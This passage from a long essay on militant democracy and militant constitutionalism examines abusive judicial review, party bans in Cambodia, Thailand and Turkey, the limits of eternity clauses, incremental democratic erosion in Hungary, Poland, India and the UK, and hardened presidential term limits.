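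An institution meant to protect democracy does more harm when the government controls it than when it is merely ineffective, because the government can use it against the opposition. Dixon and Landau use the term "abusive borrowing" for the broader practice of adopting the ideas or institutions of liberal democracy in a way that damages democracy. Rulers may adopt only the rhetoric, copy an institution without the protections that make it work elsewhere, introduce it where the conditions it needs are missing, or use it for the opposite of its original purpose. Militant democracy is easy to borrow in this way because about a third of constitutional courts already have the power to ban parties.

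Courts are useful to such rulers because people associate them with the rule of law, so a court ruling can hide the purpose of an antidemocratic measure and soften protest at home and abroad. *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) defines the term as constitutional interpretation by judges that intentionally attacks the minimum core of electoral democracy, meaning regular, free and fair elections between several parties and the freedoms and institutions these require. In the weak form, judges uphold what an authoritarian government has done. In the strong form, they attack the core themselves, for instance by banning opposition parties or abolishing presidential term limits.

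The word "intentionally" is hard to apply, because a judge who bans an opposition party will say that the party threatened democracy. An outsider has to infer the real motive from the evidence and from who controls the court. Anyone trying to prove a party's hidden aims has the same problem.

In one of the easier cases, Cambodia's government asked the Supreme Court, which it controlled, to ban the opposition Rescue Party in 2017. The party had won 55 seats in the 2013 election and come close to defeating the Cambodian People's Party, which had ruled for decades. The Rescue Party did not contest the case, but the court still examined the charges at length and found them proven. It cited leaders' speeches as evidence that the United States controlled the party. It also held that the party threatened "multiparty democracy" because its leaders had taken the "colour revolutions" as a model. These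 were mass protests, mostly aimed at making authoritarian states democratic, that brought down several post-Soviet governments.

The Rescue Party lost all its seats, and about a hundred of its leaders were banned from politics for five years. At the next election the ruling party won all 125 seats. The process had every element of a German-style ban, including a court, a hearing and a judgment about democracy, but the party that petitioned for the ban stood to gain from it, and the judges answered to that party.

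After the 2006 coup, Thailand's generals replaced the Constitutional Court with a tribunal. In May 2007 the tribunal dissolved Thaksin's original party, Thai Rak Thai, which the generals had overthrown, and barred more than a hundred of its executives from politics for five years. The party was out of office and facing an election that the military government had promised. The ban failed to keep Thaksin's supporters out of power, since they won that election as the People Power Party. Cambodia's rulers got a lasting result because they also kept any successor party from competing seriously.

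### The case against the HDP

The Peoples' Democratic Party (HDP) was Turkey's main pro-Kurdish party. In the 2019 local elections, its voters helped the largest opposition party, the Republican People's Party (CHP), win Istanbul and Ankara. On 11 December 2020 Devlet Bahçeli, the leader of a far-right party allied with Erdoğan, publicly demanded that the chief prosecutor seek a ban on the HDP. The prosecutor did so on 17 March 2021 and also asked for five-year political bans on 687 of its politicians. The Constitutional Court sent the application back two weeks later because of procedural flaws. It accepted a revised version in June.

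Can's analysis gives good reason to doubt the motives behind the application. Most of the statements cited in the application came from the 2013 to 2015 peace talks between the government and the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group, when Erdoğan and his allies had said very similar things. The application linked the HDP to the PKK partly because both wanted schools to teach Kurdish children in their own language, and it left out evidence in the HDP's favour. A few of the allegations, such as involvement in arms deliveries, would matter in any country if proven, but Can thought them too few to condemn the whole party. He estimated that keeping the HDP out of parliament could bring the AKP another 50 to 70 seats.

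Can also thought the court was unlikely to reject the application. But a ban needed ten votes, and he counted only seven judges as clearly on Erdoğan's side. The higher threshold introduced in 2010 had made the AKP safer, and it now gave the HDP some protection too. The court had still not ruled when Turkey voted in May 2023, but the case had disrupted the HDP's campaign, because the party had moved its candidates to a smaller party's list as a precaution.

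A government with friendly courts may not need a ban. In 2026 a Turkish court declared a congress of the CHP void from the outset. Party congresses elect party leaders, so such a ruling can change who runs the opposition without closing the party. Haşim Kılıç, who presided over the Constitutional Court during the 2008 AKP case, said he wished the CHP had been closed instead and called the ruling much harsher than a closure, according to Cumhuriyet's *Eski AYM Başkanı Haşim Kılıç'tan 'mutlak butlan' yorumu* (2026).

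### Poland after 2023

In Poland, the term "militant democracy" has come to be used for repairing institutions that an earlier government had captured. When Donald Tusk succeeded the Law and Justice government in December 2023, the president and the Constitutional Tribunal could still block his laws, so his government acted without new ones, an approach he called militant democracy. The government dismissed the management of public television and radio within days, and from March 2024 it stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings in the official journal.

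Stanley Bill and Ben Stanley, two scholars of Polish politics, see a vicious cycle in which each winner cites precedent and necessity to claim a free hand in reshaping institutions, and each side then recognises only the institutions it has shaped. Eijkelenberg (2026), in *Symposium on Militant Constitutionalism Part II*, draws on their criticism to argue that legal safeguards can hinder efforts to restore the rule of law and push governments towards acting outside the law. The comparison between the two sides is fair, because Law and Justice had also refused to publish Tribunal rulings in 2016.

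Defenders of Tusk reply that the two refusals were different because the Tribunal's membership had changed. In 2016 it still had a lawful majority. By 2024 it included judges appointed to seats that an earlier parliament had already filled, and the European Court of Human Rights had held in 2021 that a panel with one such judge was not a lawful tribunal. This is a good defense of ignoring rulings by panels that included those judges, but it does not obviously justify ignoring the whole Tribunal. The government was also deciding which judges counted when it was the one that had to obey their rulings.

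András Sajó, a former judge of the Strasbourg court, has made a more general case for a "militant rule of law". He warns that strict legality can stop democrats from restoring the rule of law, and he looks mainly to lawyers and judges to defend it. Eijkelenberg objects that Sajó treats ordinary voters as the danger, even though voters in Poland and Hungary removed the governments that courts had failed to restrain. He also sees a double standard in the praise for Hungary's new governing party, Tisza, whose constitutional majority lets it get around most legal constraints. Unlike Tusk, Tisza can at least answer that it has the votes to change those constraints by the prescribed procedure. But Fidesz also had such a majority when it wrote its constitution.

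Tusk's measures fit the usual meaning of militant democracy poorly, because they did not ban any party or keep any candidate off the ballot. His government was overriding checks on its own power because its predecessor had captured them, and a government trying to expand its power could describe its conduct in the same words. The presidential election of June 2025 is some evidence in Tusk's favour. The candidate backed by Law and Justice won even though Tusk's appointees ran public television, so the opposition could still win a national election and block his legislation.

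### What is left of the criticism

Turkey and Thailand disprove the strongest version of the criticism, that an incumbent can always stop a ban. An incumbent's ability to stop one depends on who may petition for it and who appoints the judges. But none of the three cases against governing parties was about weakening the checks on executive power. The Turkish cases were about secularism, and the Thai case was about vote-buying. They show that a court can dissolve a governing party, but offer almost no evidence that it would do so to stop a government from expanding its own power.

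One could design a guardian for this purpose. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can already ask Germany's Constitutional Court to review a statute, and an amendment could let the same number apply for a party ban. The governing party could then no longer block petitions, and no unelected prosecutor would gain the power to block them. Judges elected by two-thirds majorities would still decide the case. The drawback is that any opposition of ordinary size could put the government's party on trial after losing an election. Oppositions in polarized countries, where Ginsburg and Huq already thought bans unsuitable, would have strong reason to try.

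## Why eternity clauses miss lawful change made in small steps

An eternity clause avoids two problems with party bans. Nobody has to prove a party's hidden aims, because the court only compares an amendment with a list of protected principles. A governing majority also cannot keep the case out of court, at least in Germany, where a quarter of the Bundestag's members can request a review.

A court can apply an eternity clause only to a constitutional amendment, and a government can gain a great deal of power without amending the constitution. If it does amend the constitution, it can divide its plan into steps that each look too small to violate a protected principle.

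### Power that needs no amendment

Ordinary statutes rank below the constitution, so courts can control them without an eternity clause. A statute that abolished elections would violate the Basic Law, and Germany's Constitutional Court could strike it down. In July 2024, the court ruled against part of a much less drastic electoral law, which the governing coalition had passed with a simple majority. The law kept the five percent threshold for entering parliament but dropped an exception for parties that win three constituencies, and the court found the threshold unconstitutional in that form.

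Eternity clauses miss changes to what the constitution leaves to statute or to the discretion of officials. The Basic Law requires elections to be general, direct, free, equal and secret, but it does not specify an electoral system. The rule that constitutional judges need a two-thirds majority to be elected is also set only by ordinary statute, even though parliament moved other rules about the Constitutional Court, such as the judges' twelve-year term, into the Basic Law in December 2024. A majority could therefore repeal the two-thirds rule without amending the constitution. Opponents of the repeal would have to persuade the court that the Basic Law implies the rule.

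Poland's Law and Justice party won 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house in 2015, far short of the two thirds it needed to amend the constitution. The president, an ally, helped it take over the Constitutional Tribunal anyway by declining to swear in three judges whom the previous parliament had lawfully elected and swearing in the new majority's choices instead. A 2017 statute then let parliament choose most members of the council that nominates judges. Some of these acts broke the constitution, but none amended it, so an eternity clause would have made no difference.

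Budgets can have the same effect. In April 2020 Hungary's government halved state funding for every political party to help pay for its pandemic response. Fidesz, the governing party, still benefited from government advertising, but the opposition did not.

In an early case from India, a statute achieved what an amendment could not. Since 1973 the Indian Supreme Court has held that parliament may not destroy the "basic structure" of the constitution, although the constitution contains no eternity clause. This is the best-known version of the unconstitutional amendment doctrine, which lets a court strike down an amendment that destroys a basic principle of the constitution. In June 1975 a lower court voided Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament for breaches of the electoral law. Her majority then passed an amendment that barred courts from reviewing the prime minister's election,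 along with a statute that changed the electoral law retroactively. In November the Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment but upheld her election under the new statute.

### What the German court allowed in 1970

The German court has read Article 79(3) narrowly even when parliament did amend the constitution. In 1968 parliament changed Article 10, which protects the privacy of letters and telephone calls. The new text allowed the state to intercept communications without ever telling the person concerned, if this served to protect the free democratic basic order or the security of the state. It also allowed parliament to replace court review with review by a body that parliament appoints. The state of Hesse and several individuals argued that this violated human dignity and the rule of law, both of which the clause protects.

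On 15 December 1970 the court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority held that the clause exists to stop anyone from using the amendment procedure to abolish the constitutional order in substance and give a totalitarian regime a legal basis. Because the clause restricts what an elected supermajority may do, the majority held that judges should read it narrowly. Under this reading, an amendment does not "affect" a protected principle if it respects the principle in general and departs from it only in a special situation, for evident reasons.

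The court required the substitute body to be independent and to review cases as effectively as a court would. It also struck down part of the accompanying statute, because that part kept people from learning about the surveillance even when telling them could no longer do harm.

The three dissenting judges thought the majority had made the clause too weak. They argued that an amendment can affect a principle without abolishing it, and that the drafters had also meant to protect the principles against gradual decay. The majority's test could allow such decay, because a long series of exceptions can pass if each one is limited and has a plausible reason.

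A similar disagreement came up in 2004 over a 1998 amendment that let the police bug private homes. The court upheld the amendment but struck down much of the statute based on it. Two judges dissented, writing that the eternity clause now had to be read strictly, no longer to resist the beginnings but to prevent a bitter end.

By May 2024, the court had never annulled an amendment under Article 79(3). This does not prove that the clause is useless, because a two-thirds majority usually includes the opposition, and drafters who know about the clause may leave out anything that would clearly violate it. But without such a ruling, nobody knows what the court would do with an amendment written by a government that wanted to entrench itself. The 1970 test suggests that such a government would have a lot of room.

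### Hungary's new constitution

In April 2010 Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in Hungary's parliament. The constitution had no eternity clause, so a two-thirds vote in the single chamber could amend any part of it.

The new majority amended the constitution about a dozen times in its first year. One of the first amendments let the governing majority nominate and elect constitutional judges alone, whereas previously most of the parties in parliament had to agree on a candidate. In October 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on severance pay in the public sector. Parliament passed the tax again and took most budget and tax laws out of the court's jurisdiction. In 2011 it raised the number of judges from eleven to fifteen.

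Opponents asked the court to strike down the amendment that had reduced its jurisdiction. The court declined, holding that it had no power to discover unchangeable principles in the constitution (Landau 2013, *Should the Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments Doctrine be Part of the Canon?*). The question hardly mattered by the time the court ruled in July 2011, because parliament had adopted an entirely new constitution in April, after about a month of debate and with only the governing parties' votes. The new constitution took effect on 1 January 2012. In 2013 the same majority added a provision that the court may check only whether an amendment followed the correct procedure.

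The old constitution had one safeguard against being replaced in this way. A rule from 1995 required four fifths of parliament to agree on how to draft a new constitution. But a two-thirds majority could repeal that rule, and did so in 2010.

Hungary had no eternity clause, so its experience cannot show that such clauses fail, but its changes can be compared with what Article 79(3) forbids. New nomination rules, four extra judges and a smaller parliament all leave democracy and the rule of law in place "in general", as the 1970 test requires. The cut to the court's jurisdiction is the change most likely to have been annulled, because Hungary's parliament removed most constitutional review of tax laws and put nothing in its place. The German amendment had at least provided another body to review the surveillance. A German-style clause might therefore have saved part of the jurisdiction without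 preventing Fidesz from choosing the court's judges.

Eternity clauses are normally understood to limit amendments, not the adoption of a new constitution. Article 146 of Germany's Basic Law provides that the Basic Law will cease to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. The Constitutional Court has left open whether the principles in Article 79(3), the eternity clause, would also bind whoever drafts that constitution.

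Many constitutional theorists defend this distinction by arguing that a constitution grants the power to amend it and can therefore limit that power, while replacing it is an act of the sovereign people, whom no earlier law can bind. Landau and Dixon, in *Constraining Constitutional Change* (2015), object that governments can manipulate replacement as easily as amendment. In Venezuela in 1999, President Hugo Chávez's government designed the rules for electing a constituent assembly, and his supporters won about 95 percent of the seats with about 60 percent of the vote. The assembly's constitution strengthened the presidency and abolished the senate. Landau and Dixon add that limiting amendments can make things worse by giving a government that cannot amend the constitution more reason to replace it.

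They also consider letting courts restrain the replacement of a constitution. This would close the gap in theory, but a court that gets its authority from the old constitution would have to stop a new one whose supporters claim the people's approval. The court would need a lot of public support to succeed.

Forcing a government to replace the constitution may still be useful, because replacement is hard to do quietly. Robert Mugabe tried to replace Zimbabwe's constitution in 2000 and lost the referendum. Hungary's government replaced its constitution without a referendum, using the two-thirds vote that the old constitution prescribed. It therefore kept the appearance of legality that the German drafters had wanted to deny to a new regime.

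### Colombia's refusal of a third term

The best counterexample comes from Colombia, where the Constitutional Court stopped a popular president from staying in power. The 1991 constitution limited presidents to one term. In 2005 the court approved an amendment that let President Álvaro Uribe run for a second. His supporters then collected signatures for a referendum on allowing a third, and Congress passed a law to hold it. The court struck down that law on 26 February 2010.

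Colombia has no eternity clause. The court relied on its own "substitution" doctrine, under which Congress and the voters may amend the constitution but not replace it with a different one through an amendment. Landau explains that the judges considered how twelve years in office would affect the rest of the state, since a president who stayed that long could appoint many of the people who are supposed to control him, such as judges and the attorney general. Landau has little doubt that the ruling helped keep Colombia from becoming much less democratic, because Uribe had already gained considerable power over other institutions.

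The court succeeded for several reasons. Uribe could get a third term only by changing the text of the constitution, not by statute or appointment. The court had to review the law calling the referendum before anyone voted, so it did not have to overturn a result. Uribe also did not control the court. Its judges serve single eight-year terms, and the president nominates only a third of them. He also obeyed the ruling. His former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, won the election that year, so Uribe's allies could accept the judgment without giving up power.

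Landau thinks other countries cannot count on such conditions, because when a democracy is in danger, its courts often are too. A government can ignore a ruling or, more easily, pack the court, as Hungary's did. The doctrine may then fail where a country needs it most. In *Abusive Constitutionalism*, Landau concluded that would-be autocrats can often avoid the doctrine, just as they can often avoid party bans.

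Landau also objects that judges have trouble saying what the doctrine does not cover. In 2009 the Colombian court also struck down an amendment that would have let temporary civil servants keep their posts without taking an exam. In 2012 it upheld an amendment on "fiscal sustainability", but only after interpreting it so narrowly that it could not limit the court's enforcement of fundamental rights. Landau suspects that judges sometimes use such doctrines to protect their own authority.

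The Czech Constitutional Court went further in 2009, when it annulled a constitutional law that shortened parliament's term to allow early elections that most parties wanted. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* uses the protection of Czech parliamentary mandates to show that judges can misjudge how much of democracy to put beyond amendment. A court that intervenes this readily might catch more of the small steps the German court lets through, but it would also block many ordinary reforms.

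Kenya's experience suggests that a court can sometimes block amendments without relying on the basic structure doctrine. President Uhuru Kenyatta backed the Building Bridges Initiative, a large package of constitutional amendments. Two lower courts blocked it in 2021, partly on the ground that it would alter the constitution's basic structure. In 2022 the Supreme Court rejected that argument but still stopped the package, because the president had started a procedure that the constitution reserves for ordinary citizens. Procedural rules like this are easier for judges to apply than the doctrine, but a government can also satisfy them more easily on its next attempt.

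### Rules that are harmless alone

Hungary's new electoral system shows why examining laws one at a time can mislead. In *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order*, the American legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele compares it with the German system. German law lets a constituency's population differ from the average by up to 25 percent, which is more than international guidelines recommend. This has little effect on the result because the seats given out from party lists restore each party's proportional share.

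Hungary's government adopted districts that also varied by up to 25 percent, but Hungary's list seats do not restore proportionality. The government combined these districts with "winner compensation", a rule borrowed from Italy that gives a party a bonus in the list allocation for districts it has already won. Germany could hardly object to the district rule, or Italy to winner compensation, but neither country had both.

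Scheppele calls these borrowed rules "worst practices". Each exists in some respected democracy, so anyone who criticises it risks being accused of a double standard. She had earlier called the result a "Frankenstate", after the monster made from parts of different bodies. The full title of her 2013 paper *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* includes the phrase "governance checklists do not work". Someone using a checklist can find each rule acceptable and still miss what the rules do together.

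In 2014 Fidesz won two thirds of the seats with about 45 percent of the list vote. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a divided opposition also helped Fidesz and ordinary British elections can be just as lopsided. In 2024 Labour won 63 percent of the seats with 34 percent of the vote. Unlike Labour, Fidesz had written the new electoral rules itself, shortly before benefiting from them, while also taking control of the bodies that might have objected. One can see this only by looking at the electoral law, the media and the courts together.

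### India's thousand cuts

In *Killing a Constitution with a Thousand Cuts*, Khaitan places India on the same path as Hungary, Poland and Turkey, though less far along. He looks for damage that is both incremental and systemic, meaning that the steps are small but together weaken voters, other state institutions and public debate as checks on the executive. He requires the damage to be systemic because a government may have an innocent reason for weakening one institution, but simultaneous attacks on all three kinds of check are harder to explain innocently.

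India under Prime Minister Narendra Modi offers examples of each kind of step. After the 2014 election, the speaker of the lower house refused to recognise a leader of the opposition, because the largest opposition party held only 44 of the 543 elected seats and custom required a tenth. That leader was supposed to help choose a new anti-corruption ombudsman, and the post stayed empty until 2019. The government also lacked a majority in the upper house, and it labelled some controversial legislation as money bills, which that house can delay only briefly. From 2018 donors could give money to parties anonymously by buying "electoral bonds", and the governing party received more than any other. The Supreme Court struck the bonds down in February 2024, almost six years after the first sale.

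The Supreme Court used its basic structure doctrine against the government once in this period. A 2014 amendment gave the government and its nominees a share in choosing senior judges, and in 2015 the court annulled it as a threat to judicial independence. A panel of senior judges kept the power to recommend new judges. But the government could still delay acting on recommendations it disliked, without passing an amendment that the court could annul.

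None of this made the governing party unbeatable. It lost its majority in the lower house in 2024 and has since depended on coalition partners. India's example therefore supports the claim that small steps can weaken many checks, but not the claim that they always eventually make elections meaningless.

### Five steps of eight points

An invented example shows why small steps get past a court. Suppose the government has a 50 percent chance of losing the next election. The court strikes down any act that unfairly reduces this chance by more than 10 percentage points. The government then redraws the districts, takes over the public broadcaster, replaces the electoral commission, cuts the opposition's funding and makes it harder for citizens abroad to vote. Each act reduces the chance by 8 points:

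50 − (5 × 8) = 10.

The court strikes down none of the laws, although together they have cut the government's chance of losing from 50 to 10 percent. That drop is four times the limit for a single law.

Lowering the limit does not help much. If the court strikes down anything above 5 points, the government can reach the same result with ten acts of 4 points each. This takes longer, and the court will also strike down many harmless laws that cross the lower limit.

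Scheppele's combinations are in one respect easier to catch than the five acts above, because judges can ask what a new rule adds to the existing ones. Suppose two electoral rules would each take 3 points from the opposition on its own, but 25 together. A court that examines the second rule in isolation sees a loss of 3 points, but if it examines the rule against the law already in force, it sees a loss of 22 and strikes it down. Asking what each new act adds does not help against the five acts, since the answer is still only 8 points each time.

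The court would have to keep a running total to catch those. Suppose it also strikes down any act that brings the total loss since the government took office above 20 points. The first two acts survive because they total only 16 points. The third would raise the total to 24, so the court strikes it down, and it does the same with the fourth and fifth. The government's chance of losing stays at 34 percent.

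This works better than the original test, but the court has to decide when to start counting. If it restarts the count after each election, the government can take another 16 points in its second term and cut its chance of losing to 18 percent. If it never restarts the count, one government may use up the allowance and leave the next unable to make even a small change. The court could give credit for laws that make elections fairer, but it would then have to judge almost every reform of the political system by its effect on the parties.

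Nobody can measure these effects to within a few points. Researchers can estimate how many seats a new district map is worth by applying it to past votes, but they have no comparable method for estimating the effect of a new head of public television. A court might do better to count things it can observe, such as how many of the bodies that supervise the government have a majority of members chosen by that government. This would make the trigger clearer, though a long-serving government could reach it simply by replacing members who retire.

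The court also has to choose which act to annul. Striking down the latest one is simplest, but the third act in the example was no worse than the first. A government that expected this rule would pass the measures it valued most early and lose only the minor ones. Annulling all of them would remove that incentive, but it would also undo laws that people have relied on for years and cast doubt on decisions by officials appointed under them.

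Courts have used partial solutions. In its surveillance cases, the German Constitutional Court faults the newest measure. It held in 2010 that when the legislature considered requiring companies to store more data, it had to take account of all the data the state had already collected. In a 2008 case, the court found that several electoral rules combined in a way that could make a party lose seats by winning more votes. It left parliament to choose which ones to change and set a deadline of June 2011, which parliament missed.

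In a November 2019 case about a new disciplinary chamber in Poland's Supreme Court, the European Court of Justice accepted that each feature of the chamber might be unobjectionable alone, but held that together they could cast doubt on its independence. Polish judges who found that the chamber lacked independence could refuse to recognise its authority over the case before them, without having to decide which feature to annul.

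This last approach is the most promising, because it judges the condition of an institution instead of the size of a single step. It suits courts, broadcasters and electoral commissions, whose independence a judge can assess. It works less well when the damage is spread over many institutions that each remain just independent enough. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* reports calls for judges to review constitutional amendments in a similarly holistic way. But if judges considered only the combined effect of amendments, they would still miss the statutes, appointments and delays that caused most of the damage in Poland.

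### How researchers measure the steps

Political scientists also have to add up small changes, but they do not have to annul any. The best-known attempt to add them up is V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), more than 4,200 scholars and other experts help V-Dem measure over 600 features of democracy, and its data cover 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025. V-Dem combines some of these features into a Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers the quality of elections, the freedoms around them, and how well parliament, the courts and the law constrain the executive.

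V-Dem's dataset of regime changes uses a cumulative test much like the one above. A decline begins when a country's score for electoral democracy falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts as an episode of autocratization only if the total loss reaches 0.1. Researchers can therefore identify a slow decline in which no single year looks alarming, but they can't confirm it until the loss reaches 0.1.

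Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were autocratizing in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. Of these 44 governments, 32 censor the media, the most common tactic, and 30 repress civil society. Freedom of expression got worse in 44 countries in 2025, while the quality of elections got worse in only 22. This fits the idea that many governments weaken other checks before they interfere with elections.

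The report calls the changes in the United States in 2025 the fastest executive aggrandizement in modern history. The score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in one year, to its lowest level in over a century. The scores for elections stayed about the same, so a test that looked only at elections would have found almost nothing. The American case also shows that aggrandizement does not always come in small steps, and that it can happen quickly without a constitutional amendment.

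These figures depend on expert judgment, and experts may become more pessimistic when there is widespread talk of democratic decline. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised this objection in 2024 and found little sign of a global decline in more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections. V-Dem's defenders reply that such indicators miss the subtler methods modern incumbents use. Both points are reasonable, since an incumbent who weakens the courts may still lose an election, and experts looking for subtle damage may see some that isn't there.

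A country's score also cannot show which law caused the damage, so researchers who want to know that have to study the acts themselves. International IDEA's *Parliamentary rules, democratic backsliding and resilient design*, for instance, catalogues how governments exploit parliamentary procedure. Governments in Hungary, Poland and El Salvador came to rely heavily on urgent procedures and on bills that individual members introduced on the government's behalf, which receive less scrutiny. Judges and opposition parties can use such a catalogue to look for specific practices. But a long list of fast-tracked bills does not prove bad intent, because governments everywhere sometimes have good reasons to hurry.

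### Is the United Kingdom backsliding?

Britain is a particularly difficult case because it has no codified constitution, so there is no text for an eternity clause to protect. Parliament can change any constitutional rule with an ordinary statute, without any special procedure that would alert people to the change.

In *Towards a theory of militant constitutionalism*, the Dutch legal scholar Jorieke Manenschijn (2026) uses post-Brexit Britain as her main case study. She argues that backsliding is hard to detect early, especially in a country with a long record of stability. In *Pac-Man politics*, a Leiden University interview about the dissertation, she says that one or two measures are seldom the problem, but they may grow to ten or twenty, and people realise only afterwards that something fundamental has changed. In the Netherlands, she says, cuts to universities or public broadcasting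 may be a sensible way to pay for defence, but they should cause alarm if the government restricts the right to demonstrate at the same time.

Others are more certain that Britain has declined. The University of Stirling's *New research warns of democratic backsliding in the UK* summarises a study by Sean Kippin, who argues that the policies of the Conservative governments after the Brexit referendum cumulatively did considerable damage. His examples include weaker freedom of information laws, a requirement for voters to show identification, politically motivated procurement, and the suspension of parliament in 2019. Kippin thinks these measures were part of a broader trajectory rather than isolated mistakes.

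There is also considerable evidence to the contrary. The Supreme Court unanimously declared the suspension of parliament unlawful within about two weeks, and parliament met again the next day. *Democratic State, Autocratic Method* recounts that the government introduced a bill to replace the Human Rights Act in June 2022 and withdrew it a year later, after strong opposition and before it had completed any parliamentary stage. In July 2024 the Conservatives lost the general election heavily and left office. Khaitan agrees with the legal scholar Erin Delaney that Brexit was a different kind of constitutional crisis from incremental executive aggrandizement.

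These events show that courts, parliament and voters could still stop the government, but not that every check was as strong as before. For example, a 2022 law lets ministers set out priorities that the Electoral Commission must take into account, and it was still in force after the government lost an election.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as decline. Manenschijn calls the British problem constitutional backsliding rather than democratic backsliding. A law that limits the courts may seem democratic to someone who thinks an elected parliament should have the last word, but it will seem like decline to someone who thinks democracy needs strong legal limits. Manenschijn accepts that this disagreement makes it harder to say which principles need protection. She also warns, in the Dutch context, against declaring the decline of constitutional democracy too early, because people will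 stop taking the warning seriously.

Kippin blames a particular series of Conservative policies, but V-Dem's latest national score for the United Kingdom cannot confirm that he has picked the right ones. Nord and colleagues list the country among ten newly identified autocratizing countries in 2025, but Labour had by then governed for more than a year. The fall in the score may reflect laws the Conservatives left behind, measures Labour took, or both.

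## Tools aimed at officeholders and how well they work

Incumbents can usually gain power without giving a court grounds to ban their party or strike down an amendment. This may be a fault of militant democracy as a whole or only of its two best-known tools. A presidential term limit, by contrast, applies to every president who serves long enough, so nobody has to prove what the president believes or decide whether the latest law went too far. If enough tools like this exist and work, the critics have shown a weakness in the usual tools but not in the doctrine.

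### What militant constitutionalism means

The economists Jerg Gutmann and Stefan Voigt treat militant constitutionalism, which is meant to contain people already in office, as a question of how to write a constitution. They contrast it with militant democracy in three ways, which Tinnevelt (2025), in *Militant Constitutionalism and the Paradoxes of Liberalism*, also adopts:

- Timing: Militant democracy tries to keep non-democrats out of power. Militant constitutionalism also limits the damage they can do once they have it.
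- Actors: Governments carry out militant democracy. Militant constitutionalism relies on people well beyond the government, such as judges and civil servants.
- Means: Militant democracy bans parties and restricts assembly. Militant constitutionalism restricts what officeholders may do.

Gutmann and Voigt propose several measures, including a ban on amending the constitution during or just after a state of emergency, decrees that lapse automatically, and single fixed terms for the heads of independent agencies. They also praise a German rule that requires civil servants who think an order is illegal to object to the superior who gave it and, if that fails, to the next superior up. Civil servants have to carry out the order only if both superiors insist.

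Caruso and Stambulski define militant constitutionalism more narrowly, as courts striking down or refusing to apply measures that undermine the rule of law, so that an illiberal government can't use legislation as a weapon. This needs no special constitutional clause, but it depends on judges willing to choose a bold interpretation over a cautious one. Governments therefore have more reason to appoint cautious judges and discipline bold ones, as Poland's government did when it disciplined judges for relying on European law.

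Scholars disagree about whether militant constitutionalism is a new idea. Tinnevelt calls it the counterpart of militant democracy and thinks democracies need both. Eijkelenberg sees it as the latest version of a post-war habit of using law to keep politics in check. In *Militant democracy and the pre-emptive constitution* (2022), the political scientist Zachary Elkins groups unamendable term limits with party bans and argues that both act in advance and restrict freedom to protect democracy.

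The term "militant democracy" means little if it covers every rule that makes a democracy sturdier. *Thinking EU Militant Democracy beyond the Challenge of Backsliding Member States* (Feisel, 2022) warns against stretching the concept and reserves it for preventive restrictions on the political rights of a democracy's own members. An unamendable term limit arguably fits this definition, since it takes away a person's right to stand for office before they have done anything wrong. Disqualifying a former president from future elections fits too. Letting a quarter of parliament open an inquiry does not, because it restricts nobody's rights. The critics of militant democracy would be largely right if the only rules that worked against incumbents were ones that restrict nobody's rights.

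### Hardened term limits

A hardened term limit is a limit on an executive's time in office that is unamendable or specially entrenched. According to *Term-limit evasions and the non-compliance cycle* (Elkins 2021), about twenty constitutions in Latin America and Africa have an unamendable term limit, and most adopted it in the last two decades.

Elkins favours such limits because he thinks each evasion makes the next one easier. Citizens can stop a president who overstays only if many of them resist together, which requires them to agree on when the president has exceeded the limit. They learn the limit mostly at school, so they may take a generation to absorb a new constitution. A president who replaces the constitution to stay in office destroys this shared knowledge, and the next ambitious president meets less resistance.

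Elkins's historical data fit this account. He counts 41 Latin American leaders who stayed in office longer than the constitution allowed when they took office. Seven replaced the constitution with one that loosened the limit, and six amended it. Another fourteen adopted a new constitution that kept the limit, and Elkins suspects that many of them argued that their years under the old one no longer counted. The remaining fourteen made no written changes. Worldwide, leaders who overstayed had about four times the odds of presiding over a new constitution as leaders who had served equally long without overstaying. A political crisis can lead to both overstaying and a new constitution, so this does not prove that one caused the other.

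Making the term limit unamendable blocks only the most common method of evasion, constitutional amendment. Elkins says it is not a complete solution, though it does deter some presidents. Dixon and Landau, in *Constitutional End Games*, warn that it may also push presidents towards more damaging methods, such as taking over the courts.

Honduras shows both the danger and the weakness of a very rigid term limit. Its 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term in a lifetime and prohibited amending that rule. Any official who proposed changing it would lose office immediately and could hold no public post for ten years. The constitution did not specify who would decide whether an official had made such a proposal.

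In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras planned to ask voters, in a non-binding poll, whether that November's general election should include a vote on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents said he wanted to stay in power. His defenders replied that voters would be choosing his successor in that same election. The courts declared the poll illegal, but Zelaya went ahead with it. On 28 June, the day of the poll, soldiers seized him at home and flew him to Costa Rica, and Congress installed its own speaker as president.

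Gutmann and Voigt describe Zelaya's removal as an example of the automatic rule at work, but no court had tried him and found that he had broken it. The Organization of American States suspended Honduras, and a Honduran truth commission later concluded that the removal was a coup. Even an automatic penalty requires someone to establish the facts, and in Honduras soldiers acted before anyone had done so.

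The limit then failed to stop a president with friendlier judges. In December 2012 Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Hernández became president in 2014. In 2015 the chamber set aside the ban on re-election and the penalty for proposing to change it, and he won a second term in 2017.

Dixon and Landau recommend softer term limits that ban only consecutive terms, so a president has to leave but may run again later. A president who can hope to return has less reason to break the rules to stay, and rivals have time to build support in the meantime. Michelle Bachelet served two non-consecutive terms as president of Chile, from 2006 to 2010 and from 2014 to 2018. The drawback is that a president may hold on to power between terms. Vladimir Putin left the Russian presidency in 2008 but kept much of his power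 as prime minister, and returned in 2012.

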